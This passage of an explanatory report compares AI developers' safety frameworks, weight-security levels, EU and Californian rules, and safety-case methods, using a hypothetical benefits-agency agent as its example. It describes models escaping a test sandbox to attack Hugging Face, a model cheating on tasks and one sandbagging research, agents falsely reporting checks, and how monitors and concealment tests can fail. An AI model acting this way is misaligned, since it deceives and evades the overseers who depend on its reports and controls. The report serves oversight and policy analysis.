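| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse a decision | An internal governance body |

The companies don't agree on which abilities are dangerous. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so a model that was superb at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else could cross OpenAI's threshold but none of Anthropic's. Anthropic does filter requests for help with hacking, but this policy doesn't require it to.

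OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, arguing that many of the risks it poses need society-wide solutions. A critic in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* replied that no such solution could cope with the Critical level of persuasion described in the first version of OpenAI's framework, and that a framework should track risks long before they become problems.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI measure some of the help a model gives against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases in risk from going unnoticed.

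Competitors can still affect the outcome. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the other company and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. At Anthropic, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

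### What each threshold sets off

A High result at OpenAI doesn't always lead to the same precautions.

| High threshold | Stronger security | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Yes | Yes, before outside release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes, for outside release | Yes, for large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

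Hacking gets the extra entry because a model that can hack and act on its own might disable the monitoring OpenAI uses to control every other risk. The framework also calls for a report on misalignment if a model with High ability in any category can carry out a long harmful plan without human direction.

OpenAI can satisfy the misalignment requirement with one or more of five claims: the model can't act on its own, it has good values, it follows instructions reliably, people and monitoring systems would catch it, or it lacks the access to do harm. Only the claims about values and instructions concern propensity, so OpenAI could meet its standard by showing that its monitors work, with no evidence about how the model tends to behave. That may be the more reliable approach because propensities are hard to measure, but a buyer shouldn't read it as a finding that the model is well behaved. A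 critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misalignment but found the proposed safeguards inadequate and objected that OpenAI hadn't said how confident it had to be in them.

OpenAI has also changed how it tests safeguards. It used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. Its current list of possible measures includes how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. These measures are more relevant to an attacker who keeps trying.

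Anthropic offers outsiders rewards for finding ways past its chemical and biological filters, and it set itself the goal of finding more than all of them do. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system for this, compared the system with rewards programmes that ran between April and September 2026, and judged in October that it had met the goal. Beating several hundred outsiders is a demanding test, but Anthropic judged its own result, and the test doesn't show how many ways past the filters remain.

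### Security levels for weights

A company that promises to protect its model weights has to specify which attackers it will protect them from. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). Each level describes a system that could probably stop a certain class of attacker.

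| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber agencies on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
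| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

Unlike FedRAMP's classes, these levels grade the strength of the protection. They also concern weights rather than customer data, and a theft of weights is harder to repair because nobody can cancel a stolen copy. A thief who takes the agency's bank details harms the people on the list, but their banks can issue new account numbers.

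Encryption and strict access rights help protect both model weights and other sensitive data, but some defences work much better for one than the other. The weights of a leading model fill enormous files, so a developer can slow a thief down by capping how much data may leave its network. Such a cap does little to protect a list of bank details, because the list is so small. OpenAI says its security practices align with standards including FedRAMP, but that is weak evidence that its weights are secure.

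Anthropic deliberately left some attackers out of its current protections, which it calls ASL-3. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the weapons threat in question came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft. For models that could help design new weapons or automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need something close to RAND's level 4. It recommends this to the industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone. For automated research, it also recommends controls that no employee can get around, "up to and including the company’s CEO".

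### A model below every threshold

Suppose the benefits agent runs on a model too weak to reach any of these thresholds, but it still marks payslips as checked when it hasn't opened the tax records. OpenAI's table of thresholds wouldn't require safeguards against this. Anthropic's sabotage threshold wouldn't apply either, because it concerns acts that make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Developers do test for false reports and publish the results in their system cards, but not because of the thresholds.

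The companies can fairly reply that they wrote these frameworks for catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that can't cause harm on that scale won't cause it by being dishonest, so it is reasonable to check ability first. The agency has to get its evidence about payslips elsewhere.

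The filter is less reliable if the developer misjudges what a model can do. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's network in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring hadn't been running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated its earlier systems High for hacking. But the company's monitoring concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and didn't cover every run in which a model had tools.

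The test itself added to the danger. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to measure the most an attacker could get from it. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the July incident had reduced safeguards for this purpose. A capability test can therefore give a model with bad tendencies an unusually good opportunity to act on them.

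OpenAI changed its practice the following month. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on its largest planned run. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, rather than only before release. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

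The new monitoring is mandatory for training and tests that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has set the trigger lower and monitors much more, but the trigger is still capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

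Anthropic's sabotage threshold now depends on how a model is used as well as on what it can do. It covers models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Within Anthropic, such a model might be able to influence its successor's training or the evidence about its own safety. When a model meets the threshold, the company must report on both its capabilities and its propensities. At first, the argument that the model is safe may rest mostly on what it can't do. As that becomes harder to believe, the company will likely also need evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or sabotage.

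Google DeepMind's new Tracked Capability Levels are another way to intervene earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) introduces them as an extra level in certain areas, in a note added to its announcement of the framework's previous version. In the announcement itself, the company says it already applies some protections before a model reaches a critical threshold. An earlier warning reduces the harm from a slightly wrong measurement, but it can't reveal a harmful tendency that nobody tests for.

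### When a company reaches its own threshold

Under its framework, OpenAI is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security such a model needs. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached that level, but GPT-6 Astra reached it first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later.

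OpenAI acted on its threshold by moving Astra's training and testing into more secure environments and keeping many tasks paused until they met the new requirements. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it also significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking before release. But its latest published framework still contains no Critical standard, so outsiders can't compare the measures it reported for Astra with a standard it had set beforehand.

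Anthropic has had a different problem, deciding what its threshold for automated research means. The threshold can be met in two ways: AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress in AI could double in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally multiply computing power by 3 and efficiency by 3 in a year, their combined gain is 9-fold. Meeting the threshold the second way would then require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year, not an 18-fold gain (2 × 9).

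Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors, such as a chip shortage, slowed it by the same amount, the overall trend might continue, so Anthropic decided that the threshold wouldn't count as crossed. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Outsiders have already disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models have crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after that review, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that, a day before the filing,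 Anthropic had said its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. Both statements can be true, because the filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models and from its overall pace.

A threshold of this kind is a forecast about a company, not a test score, and it gives the benefits agency no information about the model it is buying.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

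The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter as written. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the company linked each level of ability to a set of protections and committed to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this arrangement with one that separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

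Its main reason is that overall risk depends on every leading developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It had dropped fixed tests in 2024 because it thought they might miss new dangers or raise false alarms.

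Anthropic keeps some firm commitments, with conditions. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has good protections. In the more difficult case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, Anthropic promises only to consider pausing. It has a point about the limits of acting alone, but an assessor can check a rule such as "no release without these controls" much more easily than a judgement about rivals' intentions.

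### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to fulfil these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The code separates the agency's questions more clearly than the companies' frameworks do. It lists a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as different sources of risk. Capabilities include skill at cyberattacks or at deceiving people. Propensities include a tendency to make things up, discriminate, or resist changes to its goals. Affordances are features of the model's situation, such as its tools, its number of users, its level of human oversight, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails or steal it. Affordances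 cover much of what the agency would call misuse potential and part of host security.

The separation is weaker when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. A company can therefore follow the code with tiers much like its old thresholds, though it must still consider propensities when it identifies and analyses risks.

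The code's separate security commitment requires signatories to protect their models at least against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is close to RAND's level 3. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it means that the security required again depends on the model's capability.

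A company can even choose different risks when it writes for a regulator. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. The document has tiers for the four risks that the code names: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from its own framework a year earlier.

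### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took a lighter approach and left the choice of capability thresholds to developers. Developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company sets and assesses its thresholds, reduces the risks, secures unreleased weights, and handles the danger that a model might evade oversight inside the company.

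| Rules | What the developer must show | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | A framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53, public duties | A framework, and a report with each new model | Everyone | In force since January 2026 |
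| SB 53, reports to the state | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework, and incidents within 72 hours | The public and a state office | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 gives a company's promises some legal force. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and violations include breaking the published framework and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It is presumably bound only by the promises in the document it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic keeps its legal commitments separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices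 beyond what the law requires.

One kind of incident that developers must report to California directly concerns propensity. A developer must report when its model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that lies to a benefits office about payslips wouldn't qualify. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect the way California implements the law to influence AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

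### Should companies set their own thresholds?

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that companies shouldn't set their own thresholds, because they too often act "in the best interest of their bottom line". It proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories write a common hazard scale within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. Each hazard level would have required safeguards, and independent examiners would check them. With a common scale, a model that is very good at hacking would no longer cross one company's threshold but not another's. The scale might be harder to apply to loss of control, because a model's danger depends not only on what it can do, as a virus's does, but also on what it tends to do and on who has given it access to what.

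The case for company thresholds is partly practical. Developers know their models best, and the tests change faster than a legislature can update a law. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. Thresholds that companies set for themselves can also affect what they do. OpenAI slowed its research when Astra approached one, at what it called great cost. Anthropic's announcement that its research is speeding up is harder to interpret as restraint, since investors might welcome the news.

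Few people now argue that company judgement is enough by itself. Anthropic's own policy states that third parties would ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Its chief executive, Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that legislation should require risk assessments and outside testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

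Outside review helps only as far as the reviewers can explain what they found. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it didn't want confidential information to help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list much of what was missing, so readers know that an independent group examined the data and roughly how much they have to take on trust.

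Lawmakers are considering stronger powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum that states could presumably exceed, and would add self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks it covers.

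## Can a safety case combine the answers into one argument?

Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case before it releases a model broadly, and OpenAI wants developers to write something similar before they continue training their strongest models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Like any assurance case, a safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. It appeals to the benefits agency because it could bring the agency's four answers together in one document without averaging them into a grade.

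The method comes from safety engineering and began formally in Britain, where *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) counts six industries that use it. Engineers have written safety cases for healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine learning in cars, among other things. They are supposed to keep a case up to date from the first design until the system is retired, because a change in the system or its surroundings can invalidate a good argument.

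A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a case. It can show that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that sound evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, a developer might claim that its filters screen every conversation for help with biological weapons, and cite tests in which the filters caught nearly everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters didn't run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. With a gap like that, even sound tests of the filters couldn't support a claim about every conversation.

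### A small case for the benefits agent

The agency needs a main claim narrow enough to check. For example, the claim might be that from January to June, this version of the agent can recommend payments, with a caseworker approving each one, while wrongful refusals, fraud losses and data leaks stay within limits the agency has set. The table divides the safety case into one branch for each question, using figures from the vendor's earlier statements where available.

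| Question | Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should support the claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host security | Outsiders can't read or change payslips, or replace the model | A FedRAMP certificate; a check of the agency's own settings | Together they cover every machine that handles a payslip | The vendor has started sending payslips to a new subcontractor |
| Capability | The agent reads at least 99% of payslips correctly and can't break into the payment software | 300 correct readings out of 300; 3,000 failed break-ins | The payslips were a random sample, and the testers tried as hard as an attacker would | A large employer changes the format of its payslips |
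| Propensity | The agent reports checks it hasn't made in at most 60 of 100,000 claims | 12 false reports in 100,000 replayed claims | The replayed claims resemble future ones, and such forecasts are usually right within a factor of five | The grader missed most of the false reports |
| Misuse potential | The agent adds at most $120,000 a year to fraud losses | A trial of fraud with and without the agent; attempts to get past its filters | The testers were as skilled and persistent as real fraudsters | Someone publishes a way past the filters |

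The fourth column takes the most work, because every entry is a further claim that somebody could dispute. The agency also has to argue that the four branches are enough to support the main claim. As drawn, they aren't, because the main claim assumes that caseworkers will catch many of the agent's mistakes, and no branch shows that they do.

Clymer and colleagues' method would make this gap easier to notice. They first describe the whole system, including the people in it, and list the unacceptable outcomes. Then they justify their assumptions about the setting and ask how each part of the system could cause one of those outcomes, first alone and then together with other parts. For example, an agency that listed refusing an honest claimant as an unacceptable outcome would soon ask how the caseworker could contribute to it.

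### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who couldn't steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it. This type addresses the capability question and requires best-effort testing that can support an upper limit on what a model can do. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. This type depends on evidence about the host and the safeguards around the model.

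In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause harm but won't, like a robber who could steal the diamond but doesn't. This addresses the propensity question. The developer has to show that the model behaved well across a wide range of situations and will keep doing so in use. Clymer and colleagues expect the second step to be hard, because tests can differ from real use and miss rare faults.

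The last type is deference, in which the head of a security company says the diamond is safe and the owner believes it. In a safety case, the expert would be an AI adviser at least as reliable as human judges. Deference doesn't match any one of the agency's questions, because someone must first establish the adviser's ability and honesty. Clymer and colleagues thought the AI systems of 2024 fell far short of this standard, but developers already delegate smaller judgements. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company asked an earlier model to look for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. The earlier model scored no task above 18 on a scale from 0 to 100.

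Host security is usually an assumption in a safety case rather than a separate argument. An inability argument, for instance, has to remain true while the model is in use. If someone invents a technique that makes the model more dangerous, the developer can withdraw the model only if nobody else has the weights.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and on trustworthiness and deference arguments later. Inability arguments are practical and can be very strong, but they stop working as models improve. A model that could do half the mental work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

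### Changing the argument but not the conclusion

A developer that runs out of evidence for one type of argument may switch to another without saying so. If the vendor installs a stronger model that breaks into the copy of the payment software in 2 of 3,000 attempts, the inability argument fails. The vendor might then reply that the agent has handled claims for two years and never tried to break into anything.

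That may well be true, but it is evidence about behaviour, and most of it concerns an older model. The vendor would now have to show how the new model behaves when the payment software stops it from resolving a stuck claim. If the vendor leaves the safety case's main claim and stated confidence unchanged, a reader will think the old evidence still supports them.

A vendor can also make the opposite slip. If it has poor evidence that its agent is honest, it may argue that the agent isn't clever enough to deceive anyone for long. This could be a good argument, but it requires tests that draw out the model's full ability to deceive.

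Developers can legitimately change the type of argument if they do so openly. Anthropic did this when it promised to write sabotage reports for models more capable than Opus 4.5. It said it didn't want to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities" to show that it was following its policy. Instead, it would assume that a model might be capable enough to matter, and argue about the model's goals and the safeguards around it.

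### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote that case in February 2026, after a pilot version by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) on the previous summer's models. Its main claim is that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing significantly to a later catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". The case doesn't cover the model's potential for deliberate misuse. It mainly concerns the model's propensities, supported by claims about its abilities and Anthropic's security.

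The case considers eight ways the model could do such harm, including planting hidden flaws in code and copying itself to outside computers. It also makes four general claims, which the evaluator METR assessed separately in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | Question | Some of the evidence | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained this way are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently | Propensity | Wide use of earlier models without warning signs | Agreed |
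| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Propensity | Simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use, study of the model's internal activity | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Capability | 18% success at secretly completing a second task | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Capability and host security | Tests of reasoning; a survey of 16 staff | Agreed, with significant objections to the reasoning |

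METR's strongest doubts were about the two claims that still depended on the model's weakness, even though Anthropic had moved away from arguing that the model was too weak to be dangerous. In the test behind the 18% figure, the model had to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Anthropic reasoned that a model this unreliable at concealment would almost certainly get caught if it had a real hidden goal. It also acknowledged that the test wasn't strong evidence and that it hadn't fine-tuned the model to maximise its performance on the test. The reasoning would fail for a model that could recognise tests and misbehave only outside them.

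METR's main disagreement was about this kind of test awareness. Anthropic had found that the model's thoughts about being tested moderately affected its behaviour, but considered the problem manageable because it had made its scenarios more realistic and monitored real use. METR still expected models to recognise the artificial scenarios. It thought the results would not be very informative until someone measured how often this happened and what difference it made.

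METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but if the assessment missed one kind of misbehaviour, it may have missed others.

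The staff survey was the main evidence about how much the model could do by itself. In their final answers, none of the 16 participants said that better tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question at first, or felt pressure to change their answers. METR also doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

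METR still agreed with the main claim, but it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before the release wouldn't have had that evidence.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed again, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its own later tests persuaded it, along with the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. When an outside reviewer "agrees", a buyer should therefore check whether the reviewer accepted the argument or only the conclusion.

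### Four claims at 95%

Suppose each of the benefits agency's four claims is 95% likely to be true. The main claim depends on all four. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If no two are ever false together, their 5% chances of failure add up to 20%, which leaves 80%. If all four are false in exactly the same circumstances, the chance that they all hold is 95%. So the chance is between 80% and 95%, however the claims depend on each other. To guarantee at least 95% in every case, the agency would need each claim to be 98.75% likely.

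The arithmetic is different when one safeguard backs up another. Suppose an automatic check and the caseworker each miss 5% of the agent's false reports. If their mistakes are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the false reports will get past both. But if both rely on a summary that the agent wrote, they might miss the same 5%.

| | Independent failures | Failures always coincide | Failures never coincide |
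|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four claims hold | 81% | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that both barriers fail | 0.25% | 5% | 0% |

When a list of claims must all hold, a shared cause of failure therefore slightly raises the chance that they do, but it can make a second barrier worthless. Even a partly shared cause makes the second barrier much less effective. If only a tenth of each barrier's misses come from the misleading summary, about 0.7% of the false reports will get past both barriers, nearly three times as many as if the barriers failed independently.

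### How one answer can undo another

The answers to the agency's four questions share several causes of failure. For example, if host security fails and a thief copies the weights, the thief can run the model without the vendor's filters, account checks or monitoring. The theft also weakens any claim about what the model can't do.

A model that games its tests can undermine the claims about both its abilities and its conduct. This possibility makes Anthropic's argument nearly circular. The assessment of the model's goals is convincing only if the model can't hide them, and the tests of whether it can hide them are convincing only if the model did its best on them.

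Anthropic tried to work around this by using models in which it had planted faults. In one exercise, an automated audit found the fault in 7 of 10 models. One of the three models it missed quietly underperformed at research, which is among the eight dangers the case covers. This evidence is useful because the researchers knew what the audit should find, but the models were weaker than Opus 4.6.

A misbehaving agent can also threaten the computers it runs on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models taking the company's internal hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face.

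The incident involved three of the agency's questions at once. The models could break in, they did so although nobody had told them to attack those systems, and the host failed to contain them. Misuse potential played a smaller part, since no wrongdoer was giving instructions. A risk estimate made beforehand by multiplying a small chance that a model would try to escape by a small chance that the isolation would fail might have been badly wrong, because isolation that withstands ordinary software faults may not withstand a skilled model that is trying to get out.

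OpenAI points out that the safeguards it uses in its products were off. In a test it designed afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of its role about a week after the breach.

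This is a good reply if the question is whether ChatGPT would do the same thing, because ChatGPT is a different system from the tested models. It can't support a safety case for OpenAI's own research computers, where those safeguards weren't running. The benefits agency couldn't rely on the hundredfold reduction either, unless the vendor showed that its agent had comparable instructions and safeguards and got a similar result.

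Incidents elsewhere can also change a developer's view of its own safety case. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Who argues the other side?

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would direct evaluators towards possible failures.

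Clymer and colleagues recommend both. Independent experts would write a risk case, and the evaluator would hear the two sides as a court does. They want regulators to fund the work so that the critics can put in at least as much effort as the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step in this direction. It gives METR's own assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The benefits agency could do something similar cheaply by asking its fraud investigators to argue that it shouldn't use the agent.

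Another objection is that the probabilities are invented. An assessor can calculate a limit from 300 payslips, but "95% likely to be honest" may be little more than a guess. High stakes also require unrealistic levels of confidence. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. To guarantee that figure with four claims that must all hold, however they depend on each other, a developer would need to be 99.975% sure of each, which is far more confidence than any test of a model's behaviour supports.

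Clymer and colleagues make the probabilities optional. The agency can use even rough ones to find which claim contributes most of the doubt, and it can try several values to see whether its decision changes. An argument made only in words can be vaguer than one with rough probabilities. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. The agency can avoid some of this vagueness by writing down in advance which observations would make it withdraw the agent, such as more than 60 false reports in 100,000 claims.

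Nobody has settled who should judge a safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest a regulator or an industry committee, but so far developers have mostly chosen their own reviewers. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's sabotage review. METR says it had to reword only one minor point, and it wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trust hadn't requested one for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). After the July incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July.

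A reviewer chosen by the developer can still be useful. Anthropic revised the sabotage report after METR's first comments, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It published the rest, so readers can see which claims it doubted and judge how much depends on them. The budget office's rules already require the benefits agency to have its impact assessment reviewed by someone who didn't help develop the agent. The same person could review the safety case, provided the agency picks someone who knows what 3,000 failed break-ins can and can't prove.

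## Should there be one certificate or several?

Few officials who buy software will read a safety case with four branches, so most will want a certificate from an assessor who has read the evidence. Whoever designs the certificate has to choose between one overall mark and a separate mark for each question. Computer security experts argued about a very similar choice in the 1980s and 1990s.

### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

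In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book. It sorted computer systems into seven classes, from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Each class specified both the security features a system needed and how much evidence was required that they worked. In the C classes, users could decide who opened their files, and the B classes added access rules that users couldn't change. A1 required the same features as B3 but stronger evidence, including a formal specification of the design.

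A product's security features and the evidence that they work can vary separately. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes two hypothetical products that are identical. Developers with top-secret clearances built one in a guarded building and documented everything, while the other was built without any of these precautions. Evaluators would have much less confidence in the second product, although it might be just as secure.

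France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom therefore graded security features and confidence in them separately in their *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. It has ten sample sets of features, and its levels from E0 to E6 rate confidence that a product implements its features correctly. An Orange Book C2 rating corresponds roughly to feature set F-C2 at level E2. B3 and A1 both correspond to F-B3, at levels E5 and E6 respectively, so a buyer can see that they differ only in the evidence that the features are implemented correctly.

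The National Research Council gave good reasons for the single grade. Evaluators work faster when they see many products of the same kind, and manufacturers can spread their costs over more customers. Experts choose the combination of features, which protects buyers who might otherwise accept a product with sophisticated access controls but no record of who used them. ITSEC allowed 60 pairings of its ten feature sets and six passing levels, compared with six passing classes in the Orange Book. Sponsors could also write their own lists of features.

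But products got no credit under the single grade for anything outside its fixed combinations. LOCK, a government-funded project, went beyond A1 in both features and evidence, but there was no higher class for it to reach. None of the computers the government had rated by 1991 included network software in the rated version, though many would be connected to networks. The council recommended a "somewhat less bundled" scheme, with optional guidelines for inexperienced buyers. It thought single grades misled such buyers into believing they could solve complex security problems by picking a product with the right rating.

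### What Windows 2000's certificate covered

The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced both schemes and kept the two grades apart. A protection profile describes what a type of product should do and the conditions in which people will use it. An Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how much confidence the evaluation justifies. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, after three years of work and millions of dollars in spending, according to RCPmag's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002).

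The profile behind the certificate was written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against casual or accidental attempts to break in. It did not cover determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro interpreted this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet or run email on it, though most buyers of an office operating system in 2002 wanted to do both.

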